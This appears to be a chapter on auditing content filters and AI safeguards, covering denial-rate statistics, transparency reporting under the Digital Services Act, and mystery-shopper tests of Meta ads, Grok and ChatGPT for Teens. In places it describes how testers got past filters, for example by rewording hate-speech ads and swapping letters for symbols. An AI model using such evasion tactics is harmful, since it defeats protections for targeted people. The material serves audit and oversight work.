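Probes and canaries take effort, but an auditor can get denial rates from ordinary traffic. A customer can count how many of its own requests the filter denied, and some companies publish totals for all their users. These rates are weak evidence about a filter unless it has denied nothing.

### One number and three unknowns

Write *D* for the denial rate, *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. The earlier formula linking them becomes

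*D* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The auditor sees only *D*, and many combinations of the other three produce the same value. All four filters below deny 0.5% of traffic.

| Filter | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Denials per 100,000 requests | Harmful requests allowed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 500 | 0 |
| Catches half | 1% | 50% | 0% | 500 | 500 |
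| Catches a tenth | 5% | 10% | 0% | 500 | 4,500 |
| Denies at random | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 500 | 995 |

The random filter would deny 0.5% at any prevalence.

False positives can't exceed total denials, so if *D* is the denial rate and *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, the false positive rate *f* is at most *D* ÷ (1 − *p*). With a denial rate of 0.5%, that limit is barely above 0.5% if harmful requests are rare. Likewise, the share of harmful requests the filter catches, *s*, is at most *D* ÷ *p*. If an auditor knew from another source that 2% of requests were harmful, a denial rate of 0.5% would mean that the filter caught at most a quarter of them.

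### No denials at all

If a working filter would deny a share *D* of the traffic, and requests are independent, the chance that it denies none of *n* requests is

(1 − *D*)ⁿ

If a working filter is expected to deny 0.5% of requests, the chance of no denials in 10,000 requests is about 2 × 10⁻²². A filter that always allows would produce this result every time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of an always-allow filter is more than 10²¹. If the expected denial rate is 0.01%, the chance is 37% and the ratio is 2.7. The customer would then need about 30,000 requests without a denial to bring the chance down to 5%, compared with about 600 at the 0.5% rate.

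The evidence is only as reliable as the auditor's estimate of the expected denial rate. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that a working filter would deny 0.5% of this traffic, but thinks there is a 10% chance it would deny only 0.01%, perhaps because the users are unusually well behaved. The chance of no denials from a working filter is then about 0.1 × 37%, or 3.7%, and the likelihood ratio is 27.

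Denials also come in bursts, because a user who gets one often tries again. If the 50 denials expected in 10,000 requests come from about five users making ten attempts each, the chance of seeing none is the chance that no such user appears, about 0.7%. The customer's own software may also be losing denials. For example, monitoring that counts only error codes would miss denials from Anthropic's classifiers.

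A partial failure is much harder to see. If the filter skips a tenth of requests, the expected count falls from 50 to 45, but chance alone moves the count by about seven either way. Canaries would find this fault far sooner.

### Where an expected rate comes from

The best baseline for a filter's denial rate is usually the same filter's record on the same customer's traffic. If a product has had about 50 denials a week for a year and then has none, it almost certainly has a fault somewhere. But this comparison can't expose a filter that never worked, since it would have shown zero denials from the start.

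A new customer can use the false-positive rate instead. A working filter wrongly denies some harmless requests, so it should deny something even if every user is innocent. If it wrongly denies one in 1,000, the chance of no denials in 10,000 harmless requests is about 1 in 22,000. The auditor has to measure the false-positive rate on ordinary requests, not on harmless probes written to resemble harmful ones.

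Published rates are a poorer guide. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* puts TikTok's removals that quarter at 204 million videos, about 0.7% of uploads. Automated systems detected about 91% of the removed videos. TikTok's rules and users differ from those of, say, a tax adviser's chatbot, so its removal rate is no reason to expect the chatbot's filter to deny 0.7% of requests.

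### Working back to prevalence

Once probes have measured *s* and *f*, only one unknown remains in the formula. Rearranging it gives

*p* = (*D* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the filter with a sensitivity of 78% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a denial rate of 2.76% gives a prevalence of 0.0076 ÷ 0.76, or 1%. The customer can then calculate that about 0.22% of all requests are harmful and got through.

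The divisor is the filter's discrimination, which is zero for a vacuous filter. The correction is then undefined, because verdicts that ignore the content carry no information about how much of it is harmful.

When harm is rare, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false-positive rate, *f*. The same denial rate would imply a prevalence of 1.6% if the true *f* were 1.5%, but 0.3% if it were 2.5%. Measuring a 2% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 75,000 independent harmless probes, so the 200 in the earlier worked example would be far too few.

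The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. If *f* is 2% on the probes but the filter denies only 0.5% of live traffic, the formula gives a prevalence of about minus 2%. Either the filter makes fewer mistakes on ordinary requests than on the probes, or it doesn't run on much of the live traffic. The first explanation is common and harmless, so the auditor should repeat the measurement with more typical requests before suspecting the second.

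### Two filters on the same traffic

The Hui-Walter method, also from epidemiology, doesn't need labelled probes, but it does need two filters and two sets of traffic with different prevalences of harmful requests. For example, a customer could run 100,000 requests from each of two apps through filters A and B and count how often the filters agree.

| Verdicts | App 1 | App 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both deny | 4,890 | 579 |
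| Only A denies | 4,910 | 2,201 |
| Only B denies | 5,610 | 4,971 |
| Neither denies | 84,590 | 92,249 |

There are six unknowns, namely the prevalence in each app and the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each filter. Each app supplies three independent equations, because its four counts must add up to 100,000. The one for joint denials, for example, is

share that both deny = *p* × *s*ᴬ × *s*ᴮ + (1 − *p*) × *f*ᴬ × *f*ᴮ

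Solving the six equations for the six unknowns gives prevalences of 10% and 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% for filter A, and 60% and 5% for filter B. A second solution swaps "harmful" and "harmless", but the auditor can discard it by assuming that both filters do better than chance. The method relies on how often the two filters deny the same request. In app 1, A denies 9.8% of requests and B denies 10.5%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would deny about 1,030 requests. They actually both deny 4,890, because each reacts to the harmful requests.

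The method assumes that each filter has the same error rates in both apps, and that the two filters err independently among harmful requests and among harmless ones. The independence assumption is weaker because filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same harmful requests, which the method then counts as harmless.

Suppose a quarter of all harmful requests are of a kind that neither filter detects, so both treat them exactly like harmless ones. Prevalences of 13.3% and 1.3% would then produce the same table. Filter A's true sensitivity would be about 60% rather than 80%, and filter B's about 46% rather than 60%. The counts could not reveal the error, because six equations with six unknowns leave no data for a check. Adding a third app would give nine equations for seven unknowns, but a blind spot that covers the same share of the harm in every app would still fit perfectly. Choosing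 a second filter that works differently, such as human reviewers, would help more.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Both of these methods estimate rates for a whole body of traffic, whereas CorrectGuard, from Faulkner and colleagues, predicts whether each individual verdict is correct. Most versions of the predictor read the traffic, but the strictest receives only a noisy numerical representation of each text.

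Faulkner and colleagues ran three filters on 13 labelled datasets and recorded which verdicts were right. They then built predictors of whether a verdict was right, using 12 of the datasets and testing on the thirteenth, and repeated this with each dataset held out in turn. The best predictors were versions of GPT-5.4 that had seen ten labelled examples. The weakest filter's verdicts were right 58% of the time, and the best of these predictors correctly judged whether they were right 84% of the time.

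GPT-5.4 returned only yes or no, so the researchers used smaller models to rank verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. With one pairing, the top-ranked fifth of verdicts were right about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. Another predictor picked out about 36% of a filter's verdicts with a 10% error rate among them. An operator could accept those automatically and send the rest to a stronger checker. The fingerprint version was much worse, picking out less than 2% of verdicts at that error rate for two of the three filters.

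The ranking can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. In the best case, the predicted chance of a correct verdict differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 21 percentage points on average. At a prevalence of 1%, the earlier working filter and a vacuous one differ in accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so an auditor could not tell them apart with an estimate this rough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a related predictor, but it reads the classifier's internal state, so an outside auditor cannot use it.

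### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The largest body of official figures on automated moderation comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. The same arithmetic applies to these systems, although they judge posts instead of requests to a chatbot.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act's wording on accuracy lets each platform choose its own test data and whichever measure makes it look best. Plain accuracy is the obvious choice, since so few posts in their tests broke the rules that even a simple classifier reached 95%. They argued instead for precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that were removed.

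Precision is easy to measure because reviewers need to label only what the filter removed, but to measure recall they must also find what it missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the filter allowed 9,724, of which 22 were harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 44,000 allowed items to find 100 misses. Wei and colleagues showed that a platform can reduce this work by using a classifier to group posts by how likely they are to be harmful, then sampling the groups at different rates. Still, the amount of work helps explain why platforms have usually left misses out.

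Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, gives only one accuracy indicator. This is the "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that Meta later reversed, and it was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. In effect, an action counts as an error only if a user complains and Meta agrees. The rate leaves out harmful posts that stayed up, so a filter that removed nothing would have no errors counted against it.

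Reversal counts also leave out mistaken removals that nobody contested. On Facebook, Meta removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 items. About 3% of removals were mistakes if every uncontested removal was correct, or about 35% if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones. Both figures are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the Act, but that rate doesn't show how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

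Even the 4.1% depends on what Meta counted in the denominator. Its rates for ordinary Facebook content in individual languages run from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. All are above the combined 4.1%, probably because that figure includes other automated actions, such as the 105 million account closures on Facebook alone.

The rules have since become stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives platforms a template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall, starting with the second half of 2025. The template covers these measures only "for automatically removed content", but recall cannot be calculated from that sample alone, because a filter's misses are in the content it did not remove.

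Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results from eight platforms. The three measures together also reveal what kind of sample a platform used. Misses make up a share *p* × (1 − recall) of the sample, and false positives a share *p* × recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1). Their sum is one minus the accuracy, so

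*p* = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 + recall × (1 ÷ precision − 2))

The last column applies this formula to six of the platforms, assuming that each measured all three figures on one sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (not ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
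| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92% for its filter. On the same sample, a filter that allowed everything would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places. The recall of YouTube's filter was only 0.15%, though this may reflect an odd way of counting more than a failure to catch nearly everything it should have, especially since YouTube reported a recall of nearly 100% for ads. Anyone who read only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to check the recall.

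TikTok's figures imply that nearly everything in its sample was harmful, so the sample could not have come from ordinary uploads. TikTok's recall of 94% and Facebook's of 52% therefore come from very different tests, and comparing them does little to show which filter is better. No single sample could produce Snapchat's three figures. Snapchat may have averaged them over countries or measured them on different data.

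Platforms were also supposed to break these results down by language, which would help an auditor find a language that a filter doesn't cover. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Even the number of removals is uncertain. Platforms must log each moderation decision in a public EU database, and for removals under their own rules, the number logged should match the number they report. LinkedIn reported 4 million such actions but logged 150,000, and YouTube reported 30 million, apart from ads, but logged 170,000.

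Meta now publishes more than the Act's template requires. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision is about 91% on Facebook, so roughly one action in 11 was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the earlier precision results as less than 0.1% of all content removed incorrectly. Both can be true because the first figure is mistakes as a share of removals, and the second is mistakes as a share of everything posted.

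Meta also samples what users see and has reviewers label it. Nudity that broke its rules made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Of Meta's regular figures, this is the closest to a count of misses, since these posts were still up when people saw them. But it is not a miss rate, because it leaves out how much the filters stopped before anyone saw it.

Labels can change over time. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, so any posts that both this AI and the filters miss could go uncounted.

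### Raising the denial rate without catching more harm

A provider under pressure to show that its filter works may point to a rising number of denials. The easiest way to raise that number is to deny more harmless content, because there is so much of it. The filter that denies 2.76% of traffic at a prevalence of 1% would deny 3.75% if its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 3%, without catching any more harmful items. If it instead caught every harmful item and its false-positive rate stayed at 2%, it would deny only 2.98%.

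Removals can also rise by accident. Meta reports that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period. Anyone watching only the removal count could have mistaken the increase for a crackdown.

*BioFirewall* (2026) compares two AI models that refused similar shares of toxin sequences but very different shares of benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxins and 38% of benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%, and the confidence intervals for the two toxin rates overlap. If 1% of the sequences that users sent were toxins, Sonnet would refuse about 38% of all requests and Opus about 7%. Sonnet would look five times as vigilant from its overall refusal rate, although Opus is much better at distinguishing toxins from benign sequences (a gap of 70 points between its two refusal rates, against 45 for Sonnet). These were model refusals, but a filter's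 denial rate would mislead in the same way.

A provider can also inflate its deny figures through its counting rules. It can count every retry by the same user, or count an exchange twice when the filter denies both the prompt and the answer. It can also include material that is plentiful and easy to catch. Spam made up 10.9 million of the 23.8 million items in Meta's EU total for Facebook, while violent threats and other incitement together made up fewer than 700,000. A rise in spam could therefore hide a collapse in the removal of violent threats.

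An outsider can sometimes narrow down why denials rose. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more nudity, Meta might have caught more of it, or Meta might have removed more posts by mistake. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least part of the rise probably came from mistakes. Davy could not determine how large a part, because many people never appeal. Meta could have found out by having reviewers label a random sample of the removed posts from each quarter.

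## Mystery-shopper audits of AI services

Published totals depend on what the provider chose to count. An auditor can collect independent evidence with a mystery-shopper audit, in which people or programs use a product through ordinary accounts without revealing that they are testing it. Retailers have long hired pretend customers to do the same. The method tests the product as customers receive it, with its real settings, fallbacks and any human reviewers, but the testers seldom learn which of these produced the result.

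### Designing the audit

*How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes one version of the procedure, used by Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media and technology for families. Its researchers adopt a range of teenage personas, from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, they use accounts registered to teenagers with the age protections turned on. Asking the same questions from an adult's account would test different settings.

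A persona needs a written script that fixes the opening messages and how the conversation will escalate. Without a script, a tester may push harder on a product they already distrust. Common Sense Media often runs a prompt more than once because answers vary.

The auditor then needs a baseline for the results. Testing rival products with the same script shows what is feasible, and testing the same product before and after a change can show what the change did. A comparison between rivals is easier to interpret because the auditor can test them all in the same week. In a before-and-after test, the results also reflect anything else the provider altered in the meantime.

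Testers should save every message and answer, and record the time, the account's age and settings, the subscription and the location. If the company disputes the result, the outcome can depend on any one of these details.

The company should also get a chance to reply before publication, since it can see causes that testers can't. Common Sense Media shares its findings with companies and considers factual corrections but does not let them edit its work. It also asks them for information before testing starts, which tells them an audit is coming but not which accounts the testers will use.

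### Advertisements that never ran

Social network ads let testers isolate a filter's verdicts unusually well, because no chatbot is involved whose refusal could be mistaken for the filter's rejection. The platform reviews each ad before it runs, and the tester sees whether the platform approved or rejected it. The tester can then withdraw the ad before anyone else sees it.

Global Witness, a campaigning nonprofit based in London, has used this method since 2022. Its *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board* (2023) describes the early rounds. In Myanmar, Global Witness submitted eight Burmese-language ads to Facebook containing real hate speech against the Rohingya minority that a UN fact-finding mission had collected. Meta, Facebook's owner, approved all eight. In Ethiopia, during the civil war, Global Witness submitted 12 ads in Amharic that incited violence, and Meta approved all 12. After a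 Meta spokesperson acknowledged that the Ethiopian ads "shouldn't have been approved", Global Witness submitted two more, and Meta approved both.

A filter with a sensitivity of 78% would approve eight such ads in a row about once in 180,000 attempts, and 12 in a row about once in 78 million. The ads in each round resembled one another, so they were not fully independent. But even if the 12 Ethiopian ads counted as only four independent ones, a 78% filter would approve them all 0.2% of the time. The results are much weaker evidence that the filter did nothing at all. If the ads are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on sensitivity is 31% for Myanmar and, counting the two extra ads, 19% for Ethiopia.

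When Global Witness ran similar tests in the US, Meta objected that the samples were very small and unrepresentative. The objection about size is weak, because a small sample is enough when nearly everything gets through. Global Witness also couldn't easily have sent many more ads, since that would have required a large number of accounts, which Meta doesn't permit. The objection about representativeness is stronger. Global Witness chose blatant hate speech in plain language and reasonably argued that real posts would be harder to catch, but its tests still can't show what share of all harmful ads gets through.

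Meta also pointed out that it can review ads again after they go live. Global Witness answered that an ad that breaks the rules can do harm as soon as it appears, and that Meta ought to catch clear violations before then. Both points are valid, but a test that withdraws its ads before they go live measures only the first review.

### Kenya: rejected for grammar and profanity

Before Kenya's national election in August 2022, Global Witness and the legal nonprofit Foxglove submitted ten ads in English and ten in Swahili. Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections* describes the set-up. Global Witness created an innocuous Facebook account and a page labelled as news. It took the ads' text from real hate messages, some of which had circulated during the violence after the 2007 election. It scheduled the ads several weeks ahead to leave time to delete them and did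 not label them as political. According to VOA Zimbabwe, it sent the Swahili ads first because it expected weaker controls in that language.

Facebook approved all ten Swahili ads and seven of the English ones. It rejected the other three under its rules on grammar and profanity. Global Witness corrected the grammar, removed several swear words and resubmitted the ads. Facebook then approved them, although they still contained clear hate speech.

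A tester who stopped after the first round would have recorded a sensitivity of 30% in English and zero in Swahili, and might have concluded that Facebook had a weak hate speech filter for English. The second round ruled that out. When the profanity and bad grammar were removed but the hate speech was kept, the verdict changed from rejection to approval. A filter with a sensitivity of 78% for hate speech would have approved all three corrected ads only about 1% of the time. Facebook's ad review was therefore active and not vacuous, since its verdicts depended on the content, but it was responding to the wrong features, like the imaginary filter that counted letters. Sending harmless ads with the same swear words would have strengthened the case, because a review that responded to profanity should have rejected those too.

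Meta replied that it had technology for detecting harmful content and dedicated teams of Swahili speakers, and that both machines and people make mistakes. WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* reports that, by Meta's published count, the company had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of content in Kenya for hate speech and more than 42,000 for violence and incitement on Facebook and Instagram in the six months to 30 April 2022. Global Witness then resubmitted two of its ads, one in each language, and Facebook approved them again.

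The count and the test are consistent. The 37,000 removals show that Meta was taking down some hate speech in Kenya, but they cover content on both networks, not ads waiting for approval. They also don't show how much hate speech Meta missed. If it caught 90%, about 4,000 pieces stayed up, and if it caught 5%, about 700,000 did. The 20 ads suggest that the ad review, at least, had a catch rate near the bottom of that range.

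According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Meta also rejected about 36,000 ad submissions aimed at Kenya over the same six months because the advertisers had not completed an authorisation process or had left out a disclaimer naming the buyer. This figure shows that the review system was busy, but it is even weaker evidence about hate speech, because an ad calling for murder could have passed these checks if its paperwork was complete.

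### Later rounds

Global Witness and others have repeated the test many times since. The table gives five of the later rounds.

| Place and date | Content | Ads per platform | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2023 | Hate speech against women journalists | 40 | Meta 40, TikTok 40, YouTube 40, X 38 |
| Ireland, 2024 | Election disinformation | 16 | TikTok all, YouTube 2 |
| UK, 2024 | Election disinformation | 4 | TikTok 0, YouTube 0 |
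| US, October 2024 | Election disinformation and threats | 8 | TikTok 4, YouTube 4 (none published), Facebook 1 |
| Germany, February 2025 | Hate speech | 10 | X 10, Meta 5 |

In the South African round, Global Witness wrote ten ads and submitted each in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. Translations of one ad are near-copies, so the 40 ads may provide little more evidence than ten would. YouTube marked 21 of the ads it approved as "limited", meaning it considered them suitable for only some audiences. A tester who records only "approved" would lose that information.

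TikTok's reply to Global Witness shows that a final verdict can badly mislead testers about a filter. The company said that its automated system had correctly flagged the ads, but a human moderator had wrongly overridden it. If so, a working filter produced the same result for the tester as one that flags nothing: 40 approvals out of 40. Outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out TikTok's explanation. The difference matters a great deal to whoever has to fix the fault, but hardly at all to the people the ads target, because the ads would have run either way.

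The UK round was the first of these that every tested platform passed, but it is weaker evidence than the failures. Global Witness (2024) reports that TikTok and YouTube rejected all four ads or suspended the accounts that submitted them. A filter that caught only half of such ads would reject four in a row about 6% of the time. A suspension also ends the test, and it is a single decision about an account rather than a separate decision about each ad. TikTok bans any reference to elections in advertising, so a filter that searched for the word "vote" could have passed without detecting any falsehoods.

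The US round in October 2024 was harder because Global Witness replaced some letters with numbers and symbols to get past text filters. Ortutay (2024), in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*, reports that Global Witness judged Facebook "much better" than TikTok. Facebook approved one of the eight ads and TikTok approved four, which is weak evidence for that ranking. If the two platforms had the same approval rate, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 28% of the time. YouTube approved four ads but published none, because it asked the testers for identification and paused the account when they didn't provide it. An advertiser with valid documents might have got those ads published.

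Swindle reports in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* that the campaign group Ekō submitted ten ads in German. X approved all ten and Meta approved five, according to Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany*.

Global Witness concludes that platforms enforce their rules more in Europe and the US than in Africa, Asia and South America, but the evidence for this gap is suggestive at best. The Kenyan and Ethiopian results fit the pattern, as does a round in India in which YouTube approved every ad. However, Meta also approved all 12 ads in a Norwegian test in 2022, TikTok caught none of the test ads in Ireland, and X caught none in Germany. The rounds also used different content, which makes them hard to compare. The evidence that platforms repeatedly approve ads that break their own rules is far stronger,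 because it doesn't depend on comparing rounds.

### Grok after new curbs

Chatbots are harder to test this way because they can give more than two kinds of answer. In January 2026, the social network X restricted image generation by Grok, xAI's chatbot, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then checked whether the restrictions worked.

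According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, six male and three female reporters in the US and the UK uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. This cover story let them make abusive requests without abusing anyone. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

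Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced images for 29 of 43 prompts. xAI repeatedly answered requests for comment with "Legacy Media Lies". Neither xAI nor X said whether anything had changed between the rounds.

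The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, which might look like the effect of a quiet fix. To test this, let *p* be the combined rate, 74 of 98, or 75.5%. If nothing had changed, the standard error of the difference would be

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/55 + 1/43)) = 8.8 percentage points

The observed drop of 14.4 points is about 1.64 standard errors. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.10). Even a hypothesis chosen afterwards to match both observed rates exactly would be favoured over "no change" by only 3.8 to 1. Prompts from the same reporter or conversation are also correlated, which further weakens the evidence. The reporters would have needed about 130 independent prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%.

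The two rounds are strong evidence that the safeguard blocks fewer than 78% of these requests. If it blocked 78%, it would almost never let through 74 of 98.

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to three rivals, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. These refusals show that a chatbot could recognise the requests as abusive. The reporters did not describe any harmless controls, such as a person asking to see themselves in a swimsuit, so the results don't show how well the rivals distinguish abusive edits from innocent ones.

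Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times. Only seven of those failures came with a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no response, returned a generic error, or produced pictures of different, apparently AI-generated people. Reuters could not always establish why. Grok's safeguards therefore stopped between 7% of the requests, if only the seven explained refusals were deliberate, and 24%, if all 24 failures were. A tester who counts every missing image as a block would wrongly attribute outages to the safeguards.

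The test also found a gap that testing the classifier alone could have missed. X had announced that Grok would no longer create sexualised images in public posts, and Grok's public account was producing fewer of them. But the same kind of request still worked in the Grok chatbot, where the reporters got their images.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after launch

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half sent before the launch and half after. The researchers were already testing teenage accounts in July, so they could rerun the same prompts on the same kinds of account.

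Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then checked what ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts contained.

| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
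| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the 201 answers in each round were independent, the fall in answers with a hotline would be about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. The fall from 77% to 74% in answers with any resource is only 0.7 standard errors and could easily be noise.

Those averages combine large changes in opposite directions. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The overall result depends on the share of prompts on each topic. With equal numbers of prompts on these two topics, the combined rate would fall from 33.5% to 30.5%. If 60% of the prompts concerned substance use, it would rise from 27.6% to 36%.

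According to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, OpenAI says its own larger data show more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 over the period. Part of the reason may be that real teenagers ask about these topics in different proportions from the test, so hotlines could have become rarer on the test prompts and more common in real use. OpenAI's figure could also be a count that rose because more teenagers used the product, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

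The researchers' 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) also served as a kind of harmless control, because the psychiatrists judged that none of them called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave a resource for 27 of these prompts (90%), but for only 74% of the prompts that did call for one, so its discrimination on this comparison was minus 16 percentage points. ADHD is only one topic, so the figure doesn't describe the whole product, but a rise in referrals alone would clearly be a poor measure of improvement.

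Common Sense Media acknowledges that its design can't isolate the effect of teen mode. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the researchers didn't calculate how often the people scoring the answers agreed. The organisation receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), though it says it keeps full control over its findings.

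### Parental alerts on new and long-used accounts

ChatGPT's alerts to parents are more like a filter's verdicts than its advice is. A parent with a linked account should receive a message if OpenAI's systems detect signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or, since 10 September 2026, an eating disorder, and nothing otherwise.

Common Sense Media tested what triggers an alert by opening more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linking each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with a backstory and a script for how the disclosures would deepen. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges. No alert arrived from any of the accounts.

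The researchers received four alerts elsewhere, all on accounts they had used for weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which called for a crisis resource, and received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource, and received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

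OpenAI gave a different explanation when it reviewed a draft, telling the researchers that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In a later statement quoted by ABC News, it said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". OpenAI updated its help pages to mention the delay only after this exchange.

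An account whose alerts are not yet active sends none, however good the detector is, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Silence becomes evidence once the alerts are active. If a working system would send an alert for 78% of the test conversations, four silent accounts favour a system that never sends alerts by about 430 to 1.

Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The strength of its result depends on how many had been linked for longer, and on whether the conversations on those accounts began after the three hours had passed. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), writing for the team that ran the test, says the team also saw failures well beyond the activation period. If so, OpenAI's explanation accounts for only some of the failures.

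The delay is itself a finding. A parent who linked the accounts one evening out of sudden worry would have received no alerts for the first three hours and, at the time, no notice of the delay. An internal test on accounts that were already active would not have revealed it.

The conclusion about accumulated history needs more support. The long-used accounts were on a paid plan, while the new ones were free. The long-used accounts had also sent hundreds of alarming prompts, which gave the detector many more chances to react. After the launch, 251 such prompts produced two alerts, a rate of about 0.8% per prompt. If 13 new accounts had each sent 20 alarming prompts with the same chance of triggering an alert, there would have been about a 12% chance of no alerts, even if account history had no effect.

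An auditor could separate these explanations by running the same crisis script on four groups of accounts, all on the same plan and linked for at least a day. Two groups would be new and two several weeks old. Before the script, one group in each pair would have discussed only homework and the other sensitive topics. Common Sense Media suggests that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months for schoolwork may be no better protected than one with a new account, but this is a guess, because neither of its two tests included such an account.

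### Testers who don't behave like users

Account age also affected the researchers' test of age prediction. OpenAI says ChatGPT can recognise a teenager who registered as an adult and switch the account to teen mode. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never switched the accounts.

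OpenAI told Fried that the system relies on several signals instead of a stated age and can take up to two weeks. It says that users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in teen mode. A seven-day test therefore shows what a child can experience in the first week, but it can't show that the system fails. Two of the signals are the hours when someone uses ChatGPT and their pattern of use. A team sending 1,000 prompts in a week may not use the product as a 13-year-old does, even though a script controls what the persona says.

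The location and status of an account can also matter. In a US test before the 2022 midterm elections, Global Witness submitted 20 ads to Facebook from an account that was outside the country and had not completed the authorisation Meta requires for election ads. Two days later, it submitted the same ads from a different account inside the US. Facebook approved three of the ten English ads the first time and two the second time. It approved two of the ten Spanish ads the first time and five the second time. Even if three Spanish ads changed from rejected to approved and none changed the other way, chance would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The test doesn't establish that the account mattered, but it shows why one account is too few. Some of the first account's rejections may also have been due to the missing authorisation rather than the content.

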